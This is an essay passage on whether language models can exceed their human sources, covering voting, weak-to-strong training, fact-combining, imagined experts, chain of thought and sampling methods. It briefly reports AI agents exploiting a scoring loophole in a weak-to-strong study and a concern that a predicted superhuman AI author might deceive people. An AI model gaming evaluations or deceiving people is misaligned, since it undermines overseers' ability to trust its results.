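E[g_b × (r_b − rₐ)] > 0.

Similarly, to beat b it must satisfy

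E[gₐ × (rₐ − r_b)] > 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0.

In words, the better expert on a question should tend to be the one more likely to have written the text on it. On each topic in the example, the better expert's score is 0.6 higher and their share of the text is 0.8 larger, so the average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

This condition is necessary for transcendence but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive even if one of its two parts is negative. Suppose that, on every topic, expert a is right 90% of the time, expert b is right 30% of the time, and a writes 90% of the text. The average is again 0.48, and the model again scores 84%. But a alone scores 90%, so the model does not transcend its experts.

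To test selection in a language model, the researchers divided their invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert a separate level of accuracy, s, for each cluster. An expert wrote down a fact from a cluster with probability

α × s + (1 − α),

where α controls how closely the experts keep to what they know. At α = 1, they write nothing about clusters where they have no correct knowledge. At α = 0.8, they still write down a fifth of the facts there. The researchers tried values of α between these two, with experts who knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model could reach nearly perfect accuracy in both cases if there were enough experts, and its accuracy rose with α.

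Voting probably also contributed to these results. At α = 0.8, an expert who knows 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing about the rest writes about 20 false statements for every true one, because 0.99 × 0.2 is about 20 times 0.01. If all the experts were like this, a model sampling at temperature 1 would be right only about 5% of the time. It could do much better only if the temperature were lower and the false answers differed. The program again generated each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experiment did not include the shared misconceptions that motivated the idea of selection.

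When non-experts do share a misconception, greedy decoding gives the right answer only if the specialists' statements outnumber theirs. Suppose one specialist knows the right answer and nine other people all believe the same false one. If the specialist writes five times as much on the subject as each of the others, the right answer makes up 5 of every 14 statements, or 36%, and greedy decoding gives the false one. If the specialist writes ten times as much, the right answer's share rises to 10 of every 19, or 53%, and greedy decoding gives the right answer.

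### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers have also trained models on answers from weaker models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as an analogy for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on the teacher's answers to new questions, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers. The main measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

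(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the larger model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

In almost every setting, the students outperformed their teachers. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The language-task results were much better with a modified training objective that strengthened the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. For the largest student and smallest teacher, this objective raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

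These results are weak evidence against the human-ceiling argument, because the students had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Burns and colleagues explain that the teacher only had to bring out what the student already knew, rather than teach it new abilities. A student that beats GPT-2 in this way may still be much less capable than the people who wrote its original training data.

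Later theoretical work showed why a teacher's systematic errors are a problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when a student's original knowledge and its new training answers are both biased, training on those answers does not generally lead the student to the correct ones, even with unlimited data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that when a teacher relies on misleading patterns, students pick up fewer of them if they represent them differently from the teacher. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a persistent gap between students trained on a teacher's answers and models trained on correct answers, and finds that a teacher's confident mistakes can be especially harmful when the test questions differ from the training questions.

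More recently, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents discovered that the most frequent answer was often correct. The researchers classed this as a loophole because it let the agents score well without using the weak teacher. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within noise.

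## Combining knowledge and imagining a better expert

Cancelling errors and choosing the right expert only work if someone in the data gave the right answer. If none of the writers could answer a question, a model would have to combine what several of them wrote, or predict what a better expert than any of them would write.

### Questions that need two people's knowledge

Abreu and colleagues tested the first possibility with questions such as who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Answering each question requires two invented facts, one from each of two experts.

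The researchers fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. In this experiment, each expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The researchers added 80,000 sentences that each combined two facts from a single expert, to show the model what a two-step question looks like. They then tested the model on about 65,000 questions that required facts from two different experts.

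The model answered 34% of these correctly. A program that ignores the first fact and always gives the most common answer of the right type scores about 20%. If the model combined the facts on some questions and guessed like this program on the rest, it combined them on only about 18%. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so nearly all of its errors came from failing to combine them.

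Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step sentences in training, but these sentences are limited in number because each expert knows only so many pairs of connected facts. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step sentences made no difference. Chain of thought, in which the model wrote down the intermediate name before its answer, raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into choosing the right expert, because each step needs only one fact that some expert wrote down.

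A network that stored the answer to every two-step sentence separately would predict the training text just as well as one that stored single facts and chained them. The two networks would differ only on new questions. To explain why a network would learn to combine facts, Abreu and colleagues therefore assume a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to find the simplest of the solutions that fit the data equally well.

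They measure simplicity by counting entries in a lookup table. A network that memorizes needs one entry for each two-step sentence. A network that combines needs one entry for each single fact, plus a fixed cost for the procedure of looking things up twice. Combining is therefore simpler when

number of two-step sentences > number of single facts + cost of combining.

Suppose an author wrote ten books and we know ten facts about her, such as her birthplace. These 20 single facts combine into 100 two-step facts, such as the birthplace of the author of a particular book. A network can memorize each two-step fact as a separate entry, or it can store the 20 single facts and a procedure for combining them. If the procedure takes as much storage as 30 entries, combining takes 50 in total. That is simpler than memorizing when all 100 two-step facts are in the training text. When only 40 are, memorizing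 is simpler, and the network can't answer questions about the other 60. This explains why more two-step examples help, even though none of them is a test question.

The lookup table is a crude picture of a real network, though. The experiment had about 54,500 single facts and 80,000 two-step sentences, so combining facts should have been simpler unless the procedure took up more space than 25,500 entries. Yet the model mostly failed to combine them. The order of a Transformer's layers may be part of the reason. If the layers that store the second fact come before the layers that work out the intermediate name, the network finds the name too late to look up the second fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies that fit this explanation, in which models often retrieved the intermediate name correctly but their higher layers did not use it. When a model writes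 the name down, the name goes through all the layers again.

Other experiments were less encouraging. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed completely to combine new facts from separate training documents unless they could write out the intermediate step. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters had some success when the two facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt. But a person has usually already connected the facts in a single document, so combining them matters least for going beyond human writers. Abreu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Ofir Press and colleagues in which larger models were no better at combining the facts they could recall. Models can therefore combine two people's knowledge in a single step, but not reliably, and they have much less need to do so when they can write out their steps.

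### Facts that no document states

Some facts appear in no document but follow from many documents together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between well-known cities and an unnamed place such as "City 50337". For example, one statement might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. The places at that distance form a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows the location to two points, and a third to one, which in this case was Paris. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer, and added noise to the distances.

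When asked after training what country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, with no distances in the prompt, the model named France and French food more often than it did for the other code-named places. The model had trained on about 5,000 distance statements for each place, and a single location accounts for all of them apart from the noise. A network that already represents Paris can predict the distances by linking City 50337 to Paris, which is simpler than storing thousands of numbers.

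The same researchers trained models on the results of single coin tosses, after which the models could state that the coin came up heads 70% of the time. Other models saw only the inputs and outputs of a function, such as 19 and 6, and could then write code for the rule (divide by three and round down) or work backwards from an output to an input. The training text never described the bias or the rule. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers tried with both.

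The models might have worked out these facts during training, or they might have recalled the examples when asked and reasoned from them then. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and it essentially failed on the cities and coins. If it could not infer the city from distances in its prompt, it probably could not have done so from recalled distances, so the inference must have taken place during training.

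The method was unreliable. The models never learned some of the functions, and even for distant cities their predicted distances were off by 283 kilometres on average. Anyone with a map and the full list of statements could also have found Paris. The results show that a model can go beyond each document it read, but not whether it could infer more than a careful reader of all of them. The practical concern behind the study was that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text and still leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

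*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines inference in the other direction, where a model uses facts from earlier training text to explain later examples. It also describes models that inferred, from examples alone, what behaviour they were being trained to display.

### Sutskever's imaginary expert

A model that combines facts still depends on people having discovered them. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever made a more ambitious argument about ability itself. He proposed asking a good enough model what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. To predict what people write, he argued, a model has to learn about the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce their behaviour. It could then guess what someone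 with a new set of characteristics would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The argument works only if people's abilities vary along dimensions that a model can learn, the model can extrapolate along those dimensions beyond the best person in its data, and a prompt can get the model to imitate that hypothetical, more able person.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn dimensions of ability. Karvonen's chess model had one for player strength, and moving its activations along that dimension changed how well it played. But chess players all play the same game and have a single rating, whereas scientific insight may consist of many separate abilities. This could even help Sutskever's case, because a model might combine one scientist's patience with another's knowledge of statistics and a third's skill at noticing odd results. The imagined scientist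 would be more capable than any individual writer, even though none of these abilities exceeds what some real person has. Imagining such a person is more like combining two facts than like extending a trend.

Going beyond the best person on a single dimension is harder. Suppose that people answer a difficult question as follows, and that a model has learned each group's habits exactly:

| Group | Right answer | Popular mistake | Other answers |
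|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Intermediate | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Experts | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Imaginary better experts, if the trend continues | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Even among the experts, the mistake is more common than the right answer, so a vote would choose the mistake. But answers change with ability, and if the model continued that trend one step beyond the experts, the right answer would become more common than the mistake. The model would then have found an answer that most experts miss, using only that trend.

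But nobody in the bottom row wrote any of the training text. A second model could make the same predictions for the three real groups but use the experts' percentages for anyone more able. Both models would have the same training loss, so predictions for authors outside the data depend on how the network generalizes. The simplicity bias is again a reason to hope that the network will continue the trend past the experts, since a steady trend may be simpler than one that stops at the edge of the data. It is a weaker reason here because we have no equivalent of counting table entries to determine which pattern is simpler for a network.

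Extending a trend can also lead away from the truth. In 1890 a physicist was much more likely than a farmer to say that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Extending the trend from farmer to physicist would produce an imagined expert even more certain of the ether, but Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity did not require it.

Describing a better expert also doesn't produce that expert's work. A novelist can write that a character is the strongest chess player alive, but has to find her winning moves to write them down. In the table's example, the right answer was already in the data, and the model only had to give it more weight. If no one has ever proposed the right answer, the model has no percentage to extrapolate from and must construct the answer itself.

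### Why a claim of brilliance is weak evidence

The prompt has to call up the better expert, and the simplest way to ask is to say that the author is brilliant. Many people who make that claim are not brilliant, and an ideal predictor allows for this. Suppose that 5% of such claims are true, that the true experts answer 90% of questions correctly, and that everyone else answers 40% correctly. The best prediction is then right with probability

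0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 42.5%.

The claim has improved the answers by only 2.5 percentage points over those of the ordinary writers.

As in the quiz example, correct answers earlier in the text are much stronger evidence. If the prompt contains the claim followed by eight correct answers, the next answer is right with probability 89%, close to the experts' 90%. However, the user must already know those eight answers to put them in the prompt.

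Developers could also make the labels more informative. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests training on text marked with its web address and date, so that a prompt could specify a reliable source. If 60% of the people who publish in some journal are true experts, naming that journal would raise the accuracy in the example to 70%. Models seem able to learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training text confirmed than from sources that it contradicted.

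Asking for brilliance can still help. One early user of GPT-3 got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself. The model could already produce the right answer, but the earlier prompt had led it to imitate a less able writer. Low temperature can also help if ordinary writers make different mistakes from one another. Developers can also fine-tune a model to treat a request for expert work as an instruction, rather than as a claim about the writer that might be false, though the model's behavior is then partly a result of the further training.

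None of these methods gets a model to imitate a person more capable than anyone in the data. No such person wrote any of the text, so every claim that one did is false. Passages that introduce the wisest person who ever lived come from novelists, advertisers and admirers. An ideal predictor of ordinary text would continue such a passage with what those writers would have the wise person say. Sutskever's proposal therefore works only if the model departs from that prediction and treats the description as true.

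### Asking for a high score

Experiments on games and simulated robots offer a closer test, because a program can attach a true score to every demonstration. In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, a network trained on records of play that paired each action with the total reward the player went on to collect. The network learned to predict the next action from the situation and that total. When the researchers entered a high total, it predicted what a player who achieved that total would do. In a toy example, a network trained only on random walks could find short routes to a goal.

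Later results were less impressive than this one, which some writers took as proof that a predictor can far surpass its demonstrators. When other researchers trained a Decision Transformer on random movements of simulated robots, it reached only 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data.

David Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed in 2022 when this kind of conditioning works. One requirement is that actions almost completely determine their results, since otherwise a high score may reflect luck. Suppose players can choose a safe option that always gives 5 points or a gamble that gives 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, and half of the players in the data choose each. Every player who scored 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 points always gambles and averages 1 point. A model that copied the players without any target would average 3 (½ × 5 + ½ × 1), and a model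 asked for 5 would get 5, so asking for 10 gives the worst result of the three. A language model asked to write like an investor who made a fortune in a single year could go wrong in the same way, because many such investors took large risks and were lucky.

The data must also contain the high scores. If a task consists of 20 choices and random players get each one right half the time, only about one game in a million has all 20 right. A model trained only on total scores may never have seen the score it is asked for, and what it does then depends on how it generalizes, as with the imaginary expert. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each choice separately can learn from games that went partly right.

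In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues used a method called Algorithm Distillation to train a Transformer to predict the actions in whole learning histories. In each history, a program began by acting at random and gradually improved over many attempts at a task. Because the program was improving, the best prediction of its next attempt was often slightly better than its previous attempt. On new tasks of a similar kind, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room, the Transformer improved from one attempt to the next while its parameters stayed fixed. It also needed fewer attempts to improve than the program whose histories it had learned from.

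Here the network imitated a process of improvement, so its performance on a new task could rise far above its first attempts. In 2023, Ilya Zisman and colleagues extended the idea by making artificial histories, adding random actions to the play of a mediocre program and gradually removing them. The trained network performed twice as well as the best play in its data. This is the clearest example of a predictor continuing a trend in ability beyond the last recorded point, which is what Sutskever's argument requires.

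That result is still far from a superhuman scientist. The tasks were simple, and the network saw the reward for every action, so it could tell which attempts had worked. Human writing contains some learning histories, such as students' notebooks and successive versions of computer programs, but most published text leaves out the failed attempts. A model that continues a written history of someone's progress also gets no reward as it writes, so it can write that a new method worked better without having tried it.

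### Requests for work above human level

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator. On this view the network resembles a law of physics, and the characters in its text resemble the objects that obey the law. A character can have any level of ability up to the limit of what the network can compute, so even a very good predictor can produce a foolish character. Most prompts describe situations that never occurred in the training text. The network continues them using regularities it learned from all of its sources together, so its characters need not be copies of real people.

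Some readers took this to mean that the network contains a running model of the physical world. Defenders of the view meant only that repeated sampling extends a text according to learned rules. That claim is hard to dispute, and it shows why "imitating people" is too narrow a description. It does not show that the rules are accurate for people more capable than any in the data.

Hubinger and colleagues use a similar picture to ask what a very good predictor would output if someone requested work beyond human ability. They argue that such a model would have to represent both writers and their circumstances, since what people write depends on what is happening around them. A prompt then acts as an observation from which the model infers what sort of world would contain that text.

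This makes it difficult to ask for a solution to an unsolved problem. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", meaning the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The model began by writing that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction because an article with that title probably would not contain a full solution. When they presented the text as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, a research organization, the model announced a full solution and described what the report would cover. They point out that this was a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt. This version of GPT-3.5 had also been trained further with human feedback, so it is an imperfect example of a pure predictor.

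Another approach is to ask the model for an article from the future, when people may have solved the problem. In a discussion of the essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky imagined a model trained only on scientific papers up to 2010, each beginning with its date and title, and then prompted with titles and dates from 2020. Predicting those papers perfectly would require making a decade of discoveries. One commenter objected that many papers report facts that nobody could have deduced from earlier ones, such as the properties of a newly discovered bacterium. Another replied that a model would still lower its loss by correctly predicting whatever could be inferred, as Charles Darwin did when he inferred from the shape of an orchid that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist.

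A more basic difficulty is that the model may predict a fake paper. A model that has never seen a paper from 2020 could treat the date as a sign of fiction and write something that a person could have made up in 2010. Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Another version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles to be inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers suggest training on texts in order of date, so that the model always has to predict text written later than anything it has seen.

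The most likely author of superhuman work may also be a machine. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose computers played 1% of the games in a collection, and half of their games reach some very high standard, compared with one in 100,000 human games. A game of that standard is then about 500 times as likely to be a computer's as a human's. Similarly, a predictor asked for research far better than any human's may predict the output of an AI system.

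Hubinger and colleagues treat this mainly as a safety problem, because the predicted AI might deceive people. They conclude that conditioning a predictor cannot safely produce work beyond what any conceivable group of humans could do. AI output in the training text also affects the human-ceiling argument, because the best demonstrator on some tasks is then no longer human. A model could surpass people on those tasks simply by matching its sources. On tasks where no superhuman system has yet written anything, a model that infers a superhuman author still has to work out what that author would write.

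Hubinger and colleagues add that asking a model for more than it can do increases risk without improving the work. They propose writing a series of prompts that describe less and less likely achievements, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when the quality no longer improves. On questions with checkable answers, the same procedure would show how far Sutskever's "pretty decent degree" extends for a given model.

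## More computation at prediction time

Even the best prompt cannot make a model compute an answer that takes more steps than the network can perform. In the list of products and primes, "8633" determines that 89 comes next, because 89 and 97 are its only prime factors. A person with the same list could work this out with pencil and paper, but the model has to predict the next token after a single pass through its layers, which allows only a limited number of steps.

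A model can use more computation on an answer by writing out its working, or by making many attempts and choosing among them. The answers it reaches this way may be better than anything the writers of its training text produced, even if its quick predictions only match that text. If so, the third premise of the human-ceiling argument fails.

### What a limited reasoner can learn from data

Standard information theory doesn't account for how much computation a prediction takes. A string that the earlier text completely determines can still look random to a predictor with limited time, as with the one-way functions.

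Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the definition of information. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a given time, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of P in bits + average surprise of the data under P.

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The remaining surprise, called time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to that observer. For example, the best program within a short time limit might be 3 million bits long and leave 97 million bits of surprise. With a longer limit, the best program might be 5 million bits long and leave 80 million. The observer with more time finds more structure and less noise in the same data.

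The researchers demonstrated this with cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A language model was given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The first row determines the answer, so a predictor with unlimited time could reach zero loss. The model learned one rule quickly and made no progress on another. On a third, its loss fell slowly because the patterns were complex but partly predictable.

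Computation can add ability without adding facts, by working out what follows from the facts already available. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, transforming data cannot increase the information they contain about the outside world. If nothing in a medical report bears on the patient's ammonia level, an hour of thought will not reveal it. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine the best move in every position, though nobody can work it out for most of them. Finzi and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It learned from the results of its games rather than by predicting text, but it shows how much ability can follow from a short set of rules.

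Learning more structure does not guarantee more skill at a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess records that gave the final board before the moves, and others on records with the moves first. The board-first models had a higher loss but learned more structure, because predicting the moves required working out how the game could have reached that board. After fine-tuning, they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at finding the best move in puzzles.

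### Writing out the steps

Chain of thought gives a model more computation, because every token it writes takes another pass through the network. In another experiment with cellular automata, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted a distant row directly with models that wrote out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step models suddenly overtook them, probably because they had learned the simple rule and now had enough computation to apply it repeatedly. The direct models had to rely on a growing collection of approximate shortcuts.

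Intermediate steps can also help for a statistical reason. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, traced this benefit to how subjects are distributed over texts. An encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate there, but the page on France may not mention the climate of the capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital has therefore seen both facts, but has rarely seen France and the climate of Paris discussed together. If it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can use each fact as it appeared in training.

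The same works for uncertain links. Suppose geology texts report that 90% of towns near a certain kind of mine have lead in their water, compared with 10% of other towns. Medical texts report that an illness is common in 80% of towns with lead in the water and 20% of towns without it. Half of all towns are near such a mine, and no text mentions both mines and the illness. If the mines affect the illness only through the lead, the illness is common near a mine with probability

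0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

If a model answers directly, it has no examples to draw from and might give the overall rate, 50%. It can reach 74% by first considering whether the water contains lead.

Intermediate steps can help even when the model's estimates for them are imperfect. Suppose each estimate lies a fifth of the way from the true value to 50%, so the model has 82% instead of 90%, 74% instead of 80%, and 26% instead of 20%. Going through the lead then gives 0.82 × 0.74 + 0.18 × 0.26 = 65%, which is 9 points from the truth, while the direct answer is 24 points away. Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for chains in which only neighbouring variables appear together in training. They assume a loss with an extra term that pulls the model's estimates towards equal probabilities, and show that the estimate through the intermediate variables is always less biased than the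 direct one. The advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. With ten links of this quality, the estimate would move only about 11% of the way from 50% to the truth.

To test the idea, the researchers generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another, and trained a small language model on each. Every training example listed the values of a few variables from the same neighbourhood. The researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from appearing together in training, then asked the models for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. Models that wrote down other variables first were much more accurate than models that answered immediately, which mostly gave the variable's overall probability. The models selected useful intermediate variables without help, and were almost as accurate as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

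The benefit disappeared when training examples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the models then had no reliable relationships to combine. It also disappeared when each example listed nearly all the variables. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in local training examples, the models' direct answers were already close to perfect.

Christiano asked whether a model reasons well only by copying human reasoning. In this experiment, the training examples listed variables in random order and contained no demonstrations of reasoning, yet the models produced useful chains of reasoning. A language model might similarly connect two facts in a way that no person has written down, as the model trained by Abreu and colleagues did with facts from two experts. But the worlds in this experiment were very simple, and choosing the next step in a mathematical proof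 is much harder than naming a neighbouring variable.

### Sharpening whole answers

A model may also give a good answer a fairly high probability and still rarely produce it, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with opening A, which has probability 0.6, or opening B, which has probability 0.4. Opening A leads to ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer that starts with A has probability 0.06. Opening B has only one ending, so its complete answer has probability 0.4 and is the most likely of the eleven.

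At low temperature, the program usually makes the wrong choice here. A temperature of 1/4 raises the next-token probabilities to the fourth power, which gives 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 for A and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for B, so the program picks A about 84% of the time. If the program instead raises the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, the ten answers that start with A get 10 × 0.06⁴ = 0.00013 in total and the one that starts with B gets 0.0256, so it picks B over 99% of the time.

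*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a result by Ji and colleagues that explains the difference. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power is the same as using a low temperature and then multiplying each option's weight by a factor. That factor is the sum of the probabilities of the option's possible endings, each raised to the same power. In the example, A has ten endings with probability 0.1 each, so its factor is 10 × 0.1⁴ = 0.001, while B has one certain ending, so its factor is 1. An opening that leaves the model unsure how to continue therefore loses most of its weight.

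Raising probabilities to a power is one form of sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs that the model already scores highly, without adding outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that sharpening can improve answers because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, just as multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than factoring 8633. A model can quickly calculate the probability of any given answer, but searching for its most probable answer is intractable in the worst case. The paper calls what the search would find "hidden knowledge".

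They also prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer if that answer has a probability above one half, because each of its tokens must then be more likely than all the alternatives combined. The answer starting with B has a probability of only 0.4, and greedy decoding misses it.

A further theorem implies that sharpening can't lead a model to a discovery that it would practically never write. For methods that sample answers and check their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the average, over questions, of 1 divided by the probability of the best answer. An answer with probability 0.4 turns up within a few attempts, but an answer with probability one in a million takes about a million attempts.

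No program can add up the fourth powers of the probabilities of all possible long answers, so Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the result by repeated rewriting. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and makes ten rewriting attempts after each block. In each attempt, it picks a random position in the text so far, generates a new version from there to the end of the block, and keeps either the old version or the new one. If it drew new versions at temperature 1, it would always keep one that was more probable than the old one. It would keep a less probable one with a probability equal to the cube of the ratio between them, so it would keep a version half as probable one time in eight. The power is three rather than four because the model already proposes likely text more often. The actual program draws new versions at temperature 1/4, so it uses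 a different formula to decide which to keep.

Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, the form of reward training behind DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Whole-answer power | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
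| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The method came close to the results of reward training without any rewards or changes to the parameters, so the base model could do more than ordinary sampling revealed. But low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of the improvement in mathematics. In programming, the method solved six more problems out of 164 than the reward-trained model, whose reward training had used only mathematics. The method also takes much more computation, since it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems.

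Later work has reduced the computation needed. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a method that aims for the same probabilities, runs 7 to 40 times faster, and matched or beat the rewriting method in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up that shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, starts its rewrites at points where the next token is uncertain, since these are more likely to be real choices between ways to continue.

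The improvement may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's whole-answer sharpening to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, sharpening scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly below the 11.1% of greedy decoding. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding. The share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Once a text begins to repeat itself, each further repetition is easy to predict, so a repetitive response can have a high probability even when it is useless.

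Length causes a similar problem. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of 0.35. A careful answer of 100 tokens has a total probability of only 0.13, even though each token has probability 0.98. Huang and colleagues generated up to 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. With GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic, this sometimes selected short answers that skipped the reasoning and were less accurate. Karan and Du found that the fourth power worked better than higher ones, which also suggests that the most probable answer is not always the best.

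### Repeated attempts and votes

A simpler way to use more computation is to generate many answers and take the most common final result. This is a vote among the model's own attempts, and it adds up the probabilities of all the texts that reach the same result. Whole-answer sharpening treats those texts as competitors. The difference matters in the example of the two openings, depending on what the ten endings of A contain:

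| Method | Chance of a right answer if B is right and A's endings give ten different wrong results | Chance of a right answer if B is wrong and A's endings are ten wordings of the right result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Next-token probabilities to the fourth power | 16% | 84% |
| Whole-answer probabilities to the fourth power | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Vote among very many attempts | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

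The vote does well in both cases, but it requires final results that a program can compare, such as numbers. Like the vote among chess players, it fails when one wrong result is more common than the right one.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the most probable of the sampled answers always beat ordinary sampling, and on every set of questions it beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Voting generally gave larger improvements. Most of these models had been further trained to follow instructions, so the results show that sharpening can work but don't measure how well it works on models trained only to predict the next token.

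The researchers also trained models on their own most probable answers to avoid the computation of repeated sampling. This raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 19% relative to the original model's greedy decoding. The training used no outside information about which answers were right.

Repeated sampling can also show whether a model ever produces a right answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Huang and colleagues found that with 50 attempts, most models produced a right answer at least once for most questions on nearly every task. The result is less impressive because some of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and 50 random guesses among four options would almost always include the right one.

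The AIME results are more informative because each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of 120 problems per attempt on average, and 30% with 16 attempts. If the model had a 10% chance on every problem, 16 independent attempts would have solved 81% of them. The lower figure of 30% means that its successes were concentrated on certain problems and that its chance on most of the others was close to zero. More attempts of the same kind would solve few of those.

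A model with a high pass@k often solves a problem at least once in k attempts, but something still has to identify the right attempt. A vote among the attempts can do this only if the right answer is common. An outside check, such as running a program or verifying a proof, can identify a rare success, but it adds information that the model's probabilities did not contain. Karan and Du found that their method and the base model solved about the same number of problems when each had many attempts. This fits the sharpening account, in which the method makes the base model's existing successes more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether reward training does more than that.

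### Thinking before predicting ordinary text

Besides changing how models answer after training, researchers have trained them to write a chain of thought before predicting ordinary text, so that the extra computation helps with prediction itself. In 2024 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced Quiet-STaR, which trained a model to generate short hidden thoughts throughout a text and rewarded those that made the following words more probable. In 2025 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the unstated thoughts behind a text, reasoning that people publish the result of their thinking and leave out most of the process.

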